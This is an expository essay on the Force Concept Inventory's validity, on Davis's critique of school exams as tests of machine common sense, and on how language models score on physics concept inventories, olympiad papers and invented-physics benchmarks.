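Hestenes and colleagues designed the FCI to measure a single concept, Newtonian force, with six parts, such as the first and third laws. In 1995 Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller of the University of Minnesota questioned the test's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

Huffman and Heller used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to get right or wrong together. If students' understanding had the same six parts as the test, the questions on each part should form a group. In data from their own university and a suburban high school, they found one group that matched the third-law questions and another that matched part of the section on kinds of force. Students who got one of the remaining questions right were not much more likely to get another right, so Huffman and Heller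 concluded that the test may measure "bits and pieces" of knowledge rather than one concept.

Hestenes and Halloun defended the test, and Huffman and Heller replied in turn. All four agreed that the FCI gives similar results for similar classes and is useful for evaluating teaching. The high reliability of the original 1985 test might seem to settle the matter in Hestenes and Halloun's favour, since it scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on a scale where anything above 0.8 is considered good enough for judging individuals. But reliability depends on the number of questions as well as on how closely they are related. For k questions with an average correlation of r between them, it is approximately

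kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On a 36-question test, the average correlation between questions (r) only has to be about 0.15 for the reliability to reach 0.86. A long test can therefore rank students consistently even if its questions are weakly correlated.

DiSessa's account of intuitive physics would also lead us to expect that students' answers to questions about the same idea are only loosely related, and Steinberg and Sabella saw an example on a small scale. No force from the blow remains on a puck after it is kicked or on a golf ball after it is hit. Of their 28 students, 46 percent answered the puck question correctly and 43 percent the golf ball question, but only 29 percent answered both correctly.

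Later researchers have not fully agreed on what the test measures either. Hull and colleagues cite an analysis of high school students' answers that found the test close enough to measuring a single thing, and another that did not find the intended groups of questions. The 2020 paper *Force Concept Inventory* cites earlier work suggesting that the knowledge involved is not a single construct.

Huffman and Heller's objection matters more for judging individual students than for judging classes. Hestenes and Halloun proposed that a score of 60 percent marks the start of Newtonian thinking and that students who score above 85 percent are "confirmed Newtonian thinkers". The 85 percent threshold is reasonable, because a student has to get nearly everything right to pass it. The 60 percent threshold is doubtful, because two students can both score 60 percent while understanding different things,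 and false positives that inflate a score by about a tenth are enough to lift a student over it.

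## Why did AI researchers doubt that school science exams could test a machine's common sense?

Every student who takes the Force Concept Inventory, however low the score, knows that water runs out of a tipped glass, so examiners don't need to check. A computer program starts with no such knowledge, and AI researchers spent decades trying to supply it before some of them proposed measuring their progress with school exams. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticized this proposal. He had spent years trying to write down everyday knowledge in a form computers could use.

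### Writing down what everybody knows

Patrick Hayes, then at the University of Essex, wrote "The Naive Physics Manifesto" in 1978 and published it in 1979. Hayes proposed to express everything that ordinary people know about the physical world in formal logic, a language in which statements have exact meanings and new ones can be derived by fixed rules. A committee would divide up the topics, such as liquids or the ways objects support each other, and meet from time to time to fit the pieces together. Nobody would write a program until the theory was largely complete. Hayes worried that researchers would distort the theory to get a program running, and then assume that the knowledge in a working program must be more or less correct.

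A cup of water is enough to show how hard this is. One might start with the rule that a cup holding some liquid will still hold it later if the cup has no hole and stays upright:

holds(c, l, t₁) ∧ no-hole(c) ∧ upright(c, t₁, t₂) → holds(c, l, t₂)

Here c is the cup, l is the liquid, t₁ and t₂ are an earlier and a later time, ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The rule fails if someone drinks the water through a straw. It also doesn't cover a half-full cup with a hole near the rim, which will not leak. "Upright" is a problem too, because a cup can lean a long way before it spills.

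How far it can lean depends on how full it is. Davis (2010), in *Pouring Liquids*, uses a condition that does not depend on the exact shape of the pitcher: the liquid starts to pour when the space inside the pitcher below the level of the spout becomes smaller than the volume of the liquid. For a straight-sided glass of height h and radius r, tilted by an angle θ, that space is

C = πr²(h − r tan θ)

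as long as the liquid still covers the bottom. A glass 12 centimetres tall and 6 across therefore starts to spill at 45 degrees if it is three-quarters full and at about 63 degrees if it is half full. People pour juice without this formula and without knowing the exact shape of the jug. They can also use what they know in more than one direction, for example to work out from a leak that the cup has a hole. Davis wanted a theory that could do the same. Ordinary software for simulating fluids can't, because it needs exact shapes to start from.

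Hayes had written a theory of liquids to go with the manifesto. It described an event as a region of space over a period of time, and it nearly always assumed that the region kept the same shape. This works for water standing in a bathtub but not for water being poured. Davis found that nobody could complete Hayes's reasoning even for the two examples Hayes had chosen, an overflowing bathtub and a tilted container. By then the theory was famous and about thirty years old, but hardly anyone had taken it further. Davis's own theory can be used to prove that liquid poured from a pitcher ends up in the pail, but it leaves out splashes, sponges, mixtures, floating objects and evaporation, and it gives wrong predictions for liquid flowing down a channel. When Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue later wrote logical rules about containers and their contents, they still called them preliminary.

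Hayes's committee never met. Researchers who tried something similar had trouble deciding what belonged in the theory, and Hayes described spending two hours arguing about whether a room contains the picture on its wall. These researchers also had no obvious way to measure progress. People use common sense while doing other things, such as following a recipe, so it is hard to isolate and score, whereas school exams come with questions and a marking scheme.

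### Programs that take exams

Programs were taking exams long before today's chatbots. In 2004 Ken Barker and colleagues described a system that answered questions from the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American high school students take for college credit. Its builders encoded its chemistry knowledge by hand, and it scored roughly a 3 out of 5, a passing grade, on two sections of the exam. In 2015 a program called GeoS, which could read both text and diagrams, scored 49 percent on official SAT geometry questions.

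The best-known project was Aristo, at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. Its leader, Peter Clark, had proposed in 2013 that researchers try to build a program that could pass New York's fourth-grade Regents science test. The institute then held a public contest using eighth-grade questions, and in 2016 the best entry got 59 percent of them right. In 2019 Aristo got more than 90 percent on the eighth-grade Regents exam and more than 83 percent on the twelfth-grade one. These scores cover only the exams' multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

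Aristo combined eight question-answering programs, and most of the improvement came from the two that were language models. Clark's team took models already trained on large amounts of general text and trained them further on exam questions. Knowledge written out by hand, which Hayes had thought essential, played only a small part.

Clark and Oren Etzioni, who then ran the institute, made the case for exams in *AI Magazine* in 2016. They wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass as a person in conversation, because a program can do well on it through trickery. They argued that a program can't score highly on a science exam without solving hard problems in understanding language and modelling the world. Exams are also easy to obtain, mark and explain to the public, and they range from simple questions for young children to questions requiring deep knowledge. Clark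 and Etzioni proposed exams as a key part of any measure of AI, but not the only part.

### The knowledge exams leave out

Davis mainly objected that exams skip what "any fool knows", which may be the hardest part for a computer, and test much that is easy for one. *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (Davis, 2015) gives two examples of exam questions that computers could already handle. One asks for the name of the movement of soil by wind or water, and a web search for that phrase brings up dozens of pages that define "erosion". The other asks for the current through a 40-ohm resistor with 20 volts across it, which a program can answer by finding the formula and dividing 20 by 40. But as far as Davis knew, no program in 2015 could say whether it is possible to fold a watermelon.

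Supporters of exams could reply that a program needs everyday knowledge to understand the questions, so its builders would have to supply it. The real SAT physics tests were not public, so Davis checked this using the 75 questions of a practice test published by the test-preparation company Kaplan. He found eight that used real-world knowledge, most of them only slightly. One describes gas escaping from a newly opened soft drink bottle and asks which law would help to work out how its "degree of disorder" changes. A student can ignore the bottle and match "disorder" to the law of entropy. Only the question about the ring on the plane needed much everyday knowledge.

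Davis used a strict standard. He didn't count a question about a car if "a mass" would have worked just as well, or questions that used pulleys, strings and resistors in their usual textbook roles. A less strict judge would have found more than eight. He also counted questions from only one test, which was a practice test. Still, the standard suits his argument, because a program that treats every car as a mass doesn't need to know anything about cars.

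The count is weak evidence about exams for younger children. Nearly every question on the fourth-grade Regents test uses real-world knowledge, as Davis acknowledged, and its biology questions cover quite basic facts. He complained that only 13 of the 45 questions on the 2014 test were about physics, that these were a rather random selection, and that some, like the ones about the bicycle and the March temperatures, were badly written. He also noticed that the test reuses very similar questions from year to year. A program trained on old exams can therefore get a misleadingly high score on a new one, even if it has never seen the exact questions.

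Davis answered several other arguments for exams. Plenty of them already exist, but he thought that researchers who took evaluation seriously would have to write their own tests anyway. He considered it a legitimate concern that researchers might write questions to suit their own programs, but he expected tests designed for people to distort the results more. He saw little value in the detailed records of how students of different ages perform, because a program's strengths and weaknesses don't match those of a person of any age.

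He accepted that the public understands exam results more easily than scores on tests that researchers invent, but thought this could also mislead people. In 2013 Stellan Ohlsson and colleagues tested ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, on a simplified version of an IQ test for preschoolers. They called their paper "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System", and *Computerworld* ran a headline saying that a top AI system was as smart as a four-year-old. But ConceptNet could not chat or make up stories, as four-year-olds can. Ohlsson and colleagues later changed the title.

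### Questions that are easy for people

Davis proposed his own two-level test, SQUABU (Science QUestions Appraising Basic Understanding). SQUABU-Basic covers things that a ten-year-old knows and that schools don't teach because they are too obvious. SQUABU-HighSchool tests the ability to connect school physics and chemistry with the everyday world.

Davis expected programs to struggle with scenarios so impossible or pointless that nobody would have written about them online, so he included a question about folding a watermelon. If every strange scenario were impossible, a program could learn to answer no every time, so he paired it with a question about putting a tomato on top of a watermelon, which is pointless but easy. In another SQUABU-Basic question, George accidentally pours a little bleach into his milk. Is it all right for him to drink the milk if he is careful not to swallow any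 of the bleach? Answering requires combining the facts that bleach is poisonous, that poisons can be dangerous even when diluted, and that two liquids are hard to separate once mixed.

Several of the high school questions are about an experiment to collect oxygen. The experimenter heats a chemical in a test tube, and the oxygen it gives off travels through a bent tube into a basin of water. There it bubbles up into an upside-down beaker full of water and pushes the water out. One question asks what would happen if the end of the tube were outside the beaker. The oxygen would bubble up into the open air, and the experimenter would collect none. In another, all the glass parts are made of stainless steel. The gas would collect just as before, but nobody could see how much there was.

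Another high school question is about heating a room from 62 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit with the door closed but a gap around it. The right answer is that air flows out, which a student can work out without calculating anything. The gap keeps the pressure the same as outside, and by the gas law PV = nRT, if the pressure P and the volume V stay the same, the amount of air n must fall as the temperature T rises. The temperature goes from about 290 to 297 kelvin, so roughly 2.4 percent of the air leaves. A person might instead pick the option that the air pressure has risen, because they remember that heating a gas raises its pressure.

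Davis wanted to test only the part of common sense that is correct, and wrote that he "emphatically" did not want machines to copy people's errors and illusions. In 1998 he had distinguished mistaken beliefs that a commonsense program might usefully include from those it should not. It might include the belief that a moving object stops when nothing pushes it, which is roughly true of most things on Earth, but not the belief that a ball leaving a curved track keeps curving. SQUABU therefore checks for the correct beliefs students bring to school, while the Force Concept Inventory checks for the mistaken ones.

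The proposal's weak point is its claim that people would find the questions easy. Davis gave no results from people. He was confident about the ten-year-olds, but he was sure only that the high school students should do well, not that they would. Many adults draw the wrong path for a ball leaving a tube, so some of the high school questions may be harder than he thought. Without results from people, a machine's failure on those questions would be hard to interpret.

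### Later models

In 2015 Davis was quite confident that computers would find at most a few of the SQUABU questions easy. He thought programs might answer some questions about time within ten years, such as whether the horses of a farmer who died 200 years ago are still alive. Nobody seems to have published a retest of SQUABU on later models, though Davis and others have tried similar questions. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists tests he ran up to July 2025, and none is labelled as a test of SQUABU.

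For *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 the beginnings of 80 everyday stories to continue. Half of the continuations were sensible, 40 percent were failures and the rest were flawed. The 2020 version of the model had succeeded 45 percent of the time on largely the same stories. Some of the stories were close to SQUABU questions. When someone absentmindedly poured bleach into a glass of cranberry juice, the 2022 model wrote that they tasted it and spat it out, which counted as a success. When the person poured in suntan lotion instead, the model wrote that the juice smelled and tasted the same. One SQUABU question is about where a baby was born if its mother was in Los Angeles and its father in Boston. Given a child whose mother was in Barcelona at the birth and whose father was in Tokyo, the model wrote that the child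 was a citizen of the world with a United Nations passport.

The blogger Scott Alexander reran six of the stories that GPT-3 failed in 2020 and got good answers on four. Davis and Marcus objected that rerunning only the failures could show where GPT-3 had improved but not where it had got worse. In their own rerun, GPT-3 gave a wrong answer to a sum about frogs on a log that it had got right two years earlier. Their marking was strict, though, and continuing a story is harder than choosing an answer from a list, so GPT-3 might have done better on SQUABU's multiple-choice questions.

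Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson next wrote 105 new science and mathematics problems. They gave them to GPT-4, once with access to the calculating service Wolfram Alpha and once with a tool for running its own programs (Davis and Aaronson 2023, *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*). Davis then gave the same problems to OpenAI's first reasoning model (Davis 2024, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*). The table shows how many each system got right.

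| Type of problem | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, 2023 | GPT-4 running programs, 2023 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations with arbitrary details (32) | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| No calculation needed (53) | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Calculations of more general interest (20) | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| All (105) | 47 | 53 | 90 |

The 2023 figures leave out answers that earned partial credit. The figure of 24 is a little high, because Davis describes small errors in two answers that he didn't list as wrong. One was for a problem about a pendulum whose cord is cut just after the bob passes its lowest point. The bob is rising at that moment, but o1-preview calculated as if it were falling.

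The problems that need no calculation are the most like SQUABU. In one of them, Joe says that he and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. Both versions of GPT-4 said this was impossible, as if the lake were a single point, but it is about 300 miles long. Other problems ask what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. GPT-3 had failed a question of this kind in 2022. In 2024, o1-preview was right whenever the astronaut stood on the side of the Moon that faces the Earth, but it gave the same answers for the far side, where the Moon blocks the view of the Earth.

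Davis first compared the models' performance on these problems to that of a "middling undergraduate", and a little over a year later to that of a strong mathematics or physics student with Wikipedia and a calculator. The problems had been online since September 2023, but Davis doubted that this explained much of the improvement. Newer models have since far outperformed o1-preview. The forecast that only a few such questions would be easy for computers has therefore almost certainly failed, about as quickly as Davis expected progress on just the questions about time.

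Davis's argument failed because he assumed that a program would probably have no way to learn that a watermelon can't be folded if nobody had written it down. That was a fair description of programs that looked up facts, but language models can often answer questions nobody has asked before by combining what they have learned from many texts. Davis also wrote in 2014 that solving exam questions would almost certainly require major advances in knowledge representation and reasoning. Five years later, Aristo did very well on the eighth-grade questions, mainly because of language models trained on text.

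Aristo's success supports Davis's main objection, however. If a program can pass the exam without the large store of everyday knowledge that Hayes wanted to write down, passing is not good evidence that it has that knowledge. A year after Aristo's result, GPT-3 could write fluently but still failed almost half of Davis and Marcus's stories. The two systems are different and nobody gave both the same test, so the comparison is only suggestive. Davis was also right that a program's abilities wouldn't match a person's at any age. GPT-4 solved some problems that Davis and Aaronson thought would challenge capable students, and failed others that they thought a middling high school student would find easy.

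Other researchers have since built tests from everyday knowledge, much as Davis recommended. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes one of them, OpenBookQA. Paid online workers wrote its 5,957 multiple-choice questions from simple facts, such as that poison harms living things.

But a machine may not answer an easy question the way a person would. Twelve of the problems that need no calculation name three cities, such as Caracas, Amarillo and Quebec, and ask whether visiting them in that order means going clockwise or counterclockwise. Most people would picture a map. Davis found that o1-preview instead put the longitudes x and latitudes y of the cities into a formula for the area of a triangle:

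A = ½[(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) + (x₂y₃ − x₃y₂) + (x₃y₁ − x₁y₃)]

The result is negative if the route is clockwise and positive if it is counterclockwise. For these three cities it is about −580, which correctly indicates a clockwise route. The method works for every problem in the set because all the cities are in the Western Hemisphere. Davis pointed out that it would give the wrong answer for a trip from San Francisco to Tokyo to Perth and back, because a flat map cut down the middle of the Pacific puts Tokyo on the wrong side of San Francisco. He did not try that question on the model.

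## When language models score well on physics tests, are they reasoning or recalling?

Most people who test a language model on physics record only how many answers it got right. Since early 2023, scores have risen from roughly a beginner's level to full marks. A model could earn the same score by working from the laws of physics to the answer or by reproducing questions and solutions from its training text.

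### From a beginner's score to full marks

About two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023) reported that the chatbot scored 18 out of 30 on the Force Concept Inventory. Hestenes and Halloun had proposed this score, 60 percent, as the start of Newtonian thinking. Six of the twelve wrong answers matched beliefs that the test's writers wanted to detect. On a question about a rocket whose engine shuts off, ChatGPT chose a path on which the rocket returns to its original sideways drift. On two other questions, it answered that whoever does the pushing exerts the greater force.

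Wheeler and Scherr (2023), in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, also found that the chatbot's wrong answers often mirrored those of students. Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt, in *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, reported that its answers were consistent with an accurate grasp of the theory but often wrong about the particular system in the question. A model trained on text could easily produce this pattern, because the text contains people's mistakes as well as textbooks. The wrong answers therefore don't show that the model expected anything to happen to a real rocket.

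In *AI and the FCI*, West (2023) gave a modified version of the test to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and to its successor, GPT-4. By some measures, GPT-3.5 did at least as well as the median student who had finished a semester of college physics, though its results were uneven. In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025) describe GPT-4's performance as approaching expert level.

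Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, tested a later model, GPT-4o, on 54 concept inventories in 35 languages, using screenshots of the questions as a student would see them on paper. In English it averaged 71 percent. It beat the average of undergraduates who had taken a course in 69 percent of the comparisons where student figures were available. It answered 81 percent of the text-only questions correctly, but only 49 percent of those that required the picture. Polverini and Gregorcic (2025), in *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, gave 15 models 102 questions, nearly all of which depended on a picture, and the models scored between 21 and 76 percent.

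GPT-4o's score on the Force Concept Inventory also varied with the language of the test, from 74 percent in Polish and Portuguese to 20 percent in Punjabi, which is what guessing would produce. A person who understands Newton's third law can apply it in any language they read well. The low scores probably reflect trouble reading the language, perhaps even the script in the screenshot, so they are weak evidence about the model's understanding of physics.

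By the end of 2025, undergraduate exam questions had become too easy to separate the best models. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, marked models' full solutions by hand and gave no credit for a correct number that came from faulty working. In late 2024, GPT-4o scored about 85 percent in both mechanics and quantum mechanics, but 56 percent in electromagnetism. A year later, on a shorter set drawn from the same questions, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored between 96 and 100 percent in every subject. They lost a few marks, some for not stating that light is an electromagnetic wave, which the marking scheme required. A more serious weakness was finding the direction of an induced current, which students do by pointing the fingers of their right hand.

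Olympiad problems are harder, but the best models reach the gold-medal standard on those too. *P1-VL* (2026) compares models with the students who sat 13 olympiad papers in 2024 and 2025. Gemini 3 Pro reached the gold standard on all 13, and GPT-5.2 reached gold on 12 and silver on the other. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 42.7 across the contests, just above the top students' average of 42.2. It scored lower than the top student on the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (25.2 against 29.2 out of 30) and much higher on a mechanics contest (86 against 62 out of 100). *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (March 2026) reported that a Gemini agent got full marks on the 2025 international theory paper, where earlier AI systems had scored between 72 and 78 percent.

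### What a model may have seen already

The 2025 olympiad took place in July, so people had been posting and discussing its problems online for more than seven months before that perfect score. Researchers call a test contaminated if its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The problem resembles the one in Hull's online course, where several otherwise weak students got every question on the Force Concept Inventory right.

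*Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* raises the possibility that ChatGPT had memorised the answers, because the inventory is so widely used. But a model that had memorised the answer key would not have got twelve questions wrong. Kortemeyer and colleagues add that researchers usually publish the answers separately from the questions, which makes it harder for a model to connect them. They also note that the more obscure inventories are less likely to be in the training data. They couldn't check, because OpenAI doesn't disclose what it trains on.

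Recall also comes in degrees. A model may have seen the exact question, the same question with different numbers, or thousands of textbook problems that the same method solves. In the last case, it is in much the same position as the South Korean students whose long practice hardly improved their grasp of the concepts.

Testing a model on a new exam rules out the possibility that it memorised the exact questions. *ScienceArena* (2026) tests models on recently published olympiad papers, including the international physics paper that students sat on 8 July 2026. 千龙网's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese news portal, reports that Huawei's assistant Xiaoyi scored 28.6 out of 30 on that paper. It also says that the assistant took part alongside the students and that its answers were marked to the official standard. If so, memorised questions do not explain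 the score, though practice on decades of earlier olympiads might partly explain it.

### A test that had never been online

Olympiad problems require long calculations, which models now do well, so these problems are a weaker test of conceptual understanding. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave models a concept test they could not have seen. Researchers at the University of Trento had recently written its 21 multiple-choice questions about how motion looks to moving observers, and 267 first-year physics students had answered them. Neither the questions nor the answers had appeared online, and the paper describing the test came out after the models' training data ended.

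Between December 2025 and January 2026, Tufino and colleagues gave three models a screenshot of each question 30 times and collected 1,890 answers. They told the models to describe the picture, work through the physics and then choose an option.

| | Average score | Questions right every time | Questions right less than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
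| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| Students | 62% | 0 | 7 |

The comparison is unfair to GPT-5.2 because its reasoning mode was off, while the Gemini models had theirs on. Tufino and colleagues wanted all three models to have the same temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and OpenAI lets users set it only when reasoning is off. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 scored about 85 percent.

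On one question, 40 percent of the students chose the same wrong option, but the models never chose it in 90 answers. The models could not have memorised the question. On most of the test, they similarly avoided errors that tempt people.

Tufino and colleagues also read every response, including the correct ones, and judged it separately for three kinds of error. They counted a visual error if the model described the picture wrongly, a reasoning error if it applied the wrong physics, and a coordination error if the option it chose didn't follow from what it had written. They judged only the written answer, which may not reflect how the model arrived at its choice.

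One question shows why it helps to separate the picture from the physics. Roberto sits on a bridge and watches Alice pass on a boat that is moving steadily along the river. At that moment, a drone sets off straight across the river. Is it faster or slower for Alice than for Roberto? To get the drone's velocity as Alice sees it, subtract the boat's velocity from it. If the drone moves across the river at speed u and the boat along it at speed v, the two are at right angles, and Alice sees the drone moving at

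√(u² + v²)

When a drone crosses a moving boat's path at right angles, its speed relative to someone on the boat is always more than u, its speed relative to someone standing still. For example, a drone crossing at 5 metres per second moves at about 5.4 relative to someone on a boat doing 2. About 84 percent of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 got it wrong all 30 times, always answering that nobody could tell without knowing the speeds.

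In every one of the 30 responses, GPT-5.2 had described the drone as moving partly along the river, and its physics was then correct. Suppose that the drone's 5 metres per second consisted of 4 across the river and 3 along it, in the same direction as the boat. For Alice, its speed would be

√(4² + (3 − v)²)

If the boat is doing 2 metres per second, this is about 4.1, which is slower than the speed Roberto sees. If the boat is doing 7, it is about 5.7, which is faster. So nobody could tell which is faster without knowing the speeds. GPT-5.2 had given the right answer to a different question, and turning on its reasoning mode hardly helped.

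Most of the models' errors on this test were visual, including all of Gemini 3 Flash's, but some were about physics. In one question, a pendulum with a rigid rod is in free fall. For an observer falling with it, gravity seems to vanish, so the rod keeps the bob moving in a circle at constant speed. In 12 of its 30 answers, GPT-5.2 wrote that the circular motion could not last and the bob would go in a straight line. A straight line wasn't among the options, so it chose a parabola as the closest. With reasoning on, it got this question right every time.

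The hardest question for the models was about water in a container sliding down a rough slope. Without friction, the water's surface would be parallel to the slope. Friction reduces the container's acceleration to

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

where θ is the angle of the slope and μ measures how rough it is. Relative to the container, the water then behaves as if gravity pulled it down the slope with strength μg cos θ and into the slope with strength g cos θ. The surface settles at right angles to this combined pull, so it tilts from the horizontal by

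θ − arctan μ

On a 30-degree slope with μ = 0.2, the water's surface tilts about 19 degrees. Gemini 3 Flash answered this question correctly 57 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 33 percent and GPT-5.2 3 percent. In its one correct answer, GPT-5.2 calculated that the water would tilt more steeply than the slope, which is impossible, then misread the options and so chose the right one. A teacher who marked only the chosen letter would have taken this answer as evidence of understanding.

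When the models got a question wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong option repeatedly, and it often wasn't the one students chose most. Early ChatGPT's errors had looked like students' errors, but these models' errors mostly came from misreading a drawing. Donaldson and colleagues gave 15 problems that could only be solved from a diagram to Gemini 3 Pro. It got full marks in mechanics and electromagnetism, and they concluded that diagrams were no longer a fundamental barrier. Their problems involved circuits, forces on slopes and particle diagrams, whereas the Trento test used hand-drawn scenes in perspective, many from a moving observer's point of view. A good score on one kind of picture evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

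### Familiar problems with something changed

Translation also accidentally altered the first question on the Trento test, which concerns an observer who moves along with an object. The English version used the word "comoving" for this. GPT-5.2 got the question wrong in 97 percent of attempts, although 87 percent of the students, who had read it in Italian, got it right. When Tufino and colleagues replaced "comoving" with "attached", GPT-5.2 got it right 80 percent of the time. They think the model interpreted "comoving" in a specialised sense used in some writing on Einstein's relativity. The Gemini models were right every time with either word.

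Changing one word did not change the physics, so a score that depends on that word measures something besides physics. People's answers can also depend on details that don't affect the physics. In Kaiser's experiments, more people correctly drew a straight path for water leaving a curved tube than for a ball leaving the same tube.

Researchers also alter problems to see whether a model that solves the familiar version can solve the new one. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes the most-cited example, which comes from school mathematics. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding irrelevant information to word problems could lower a model's accuracy by more than 60 percentage points. In physics, a 2025 benchmark called ABench-Physics generates several variants of a problem and counts it as solved only if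 the model gets every variant right. This is a strict standard, because a model that gets each variant right nine times out of ten, with independent errors, would get five in a row right only 59 percent of the time.

An exam can contain such variants without anyone planning them, because some questions closely resemble a much more common one. Donaldson and colleagues found that early models often answered the common question instead. In one problem about special relativity, students had to convert a measurement made by a moving observer into that of a stationary one:

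x = γ(x′ + vt′)

Here x and x′ are the positions that the stationary and moving observers measure, t′ is the moving observer's time, v is their relative speed and γ is a number that depends on v. The models kept using the formula for the opposite conversion, x′ = γ(x − vt), which is far more common in physics texts.

Another problem showed a block on a slope with a force pushing it horizontally. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often treated the force as if it ran parallel to the slope, as it does in most textbook problems. Holding a block of weight W still on a frictionless slope takes a force of W sin θ if the force is parallel to the slope, but W tan θ if it is horizontal. On a 30-degree slope, these are 0.50 and 0.58 of the weight.

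In these examples recall interfered with reasoning, though the newer models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did well on the slope problem. The reasoning model o3 also solved the rewritten PISA problems that Strohmaier and colleagues gave it. But PISA problems are school mathematics, and the physics examples come from a handful of questions, so it is hard to say how often a small change to a physics problem makes a current model fail.

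### Invented physics

A model could still have learned the method for solving an altered problem. Zhang avoided this by inventing worlds with different physical laws, and tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on them. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The test had four stages. The model read 10 to 12 observations in plain language and proposed a short list of rules to explain them. It then rewrote the rules precisely, stating when each applied. Next it used the rules to predict what would happen in new situations, and finally it checked its own work for mistakes. Each stage took place in a new session, and the model received only the text it had produced earlier. A Claude model and a GPT model marked every answer, so each sometimes marked work from its own model family, and a human settled their disagreements. To pass, a run had to get the first three stages entirely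 right. Zhang ran each model five times in each world.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

In the first world, force produces speed instead of acceleration. A block reaches its full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant the pull ends. The models had to discover this without using words such as "mass", "velocity" or "friction", which Zhang banned to stop them from reciting textbook physics.

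The total of 6 passes in 15 runs understates how well the models did, because in this world and the Aristotelian one Zhang also required the list of rules to be well organised. Counting only the physics, 9 runs passed. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five of its runs, and its three failures were all for poor organisation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much weaker, and brought back F = ma in four of its five runs. In 45 numerical predictions, though, no model combined the right direction of change with the ratio that F = ma would produce.

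However, F = mv is not completely new. The idea that motion needs a force to keep it going is among the best-known misconceptions in physics teaching, and many texts explain what it implies.

The second world followed Aristotle's physics. The observations included a cart that stopped soon after someone let go of it, and the intended rules were that heavy things fall faster and that smoke and flame rise on their own. Runs failed if they used Newtonian ideas. One run of Claude described some bodies as "denser", which derives from a banned word. In another, it predicted that a feather in a chamber with no air would fall straight down, but the intended answer was that no such chamber can exist.

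But the cart does stop, and friction explains why. A model that uses Newton's physics to explain everyday observations explains them correctly, and its only failure is not keeping to Aristotle's physics. This part of the test measures how well a model can set Newton's physics aside, which is a useful skill but different from understanding physics.

In the third world, Decay World, everything runs down at 1 percent per second, even without friction or air resistance. A weight on a spring that swings 10 centimetres at first swings only 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. The same rate applies to the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit. In eight of the 15 runs, the model failed at the first stage, most often because it didn't notice that the same rate applied to everything.

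The models then made 60 numerical predictions. All 60 had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong size, usually because the model had gone back to standard physics. According to Zhang, the typical mistake was to assume that energy was the quantity that decayed and to calculate everything else from that. In real physics, the energy of a weight on a spring is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the swing shrinks by 1 percent per second, the energy shrinks by about 2 percent. A model that applied the 2 percent rate to something proportional to energy would predict that it falls to 13 percent of its starting value in 100 seconds, instead of 37 percent.

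The zero is less damning than it looks, partly because a run passed the third stage only if it got all four numerical predictions and a fifth, non-numerical one right. If each numerical prediction has a 62 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, all four will be right only about 15 percent of the time, or in about two runs of 15. One run did pass this stage, but it had already failed the first two.

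The other problem is that the invented law cannot hold for every quantity at once. Zhang applies it to the width of a pendulum's swing. For small swings, the height to which the bob rises is proportional to the square of that width, so if the width shrinks by 1 percent per second, the height must shrink by about 2 percent. Both can be measured with a ruler, so the "right" ratio depends on which one the examiner had in mind, much as it does in some of the school questions that Davis criticised. Some of the 23 ratios marked wrong may therefore be defensible, though many are probably the slips back to energy that Zhang found.

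The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 runs with an error in at least one of the first three stages, the model's review reported no earlier error.

### Stating a law and using it

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, tested vision-language models on collisions between simple objects such as cubes and spheres. A model saw the opening image of a computer-generated video and chose what would happen to one of the objects. Some of the collisions obeyed real physics. When a moving object hits an identical one at rest and no energy is lost, conservation of momentum and of energy require

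v = v₁ + v₂

v² = v₁² + v₂²

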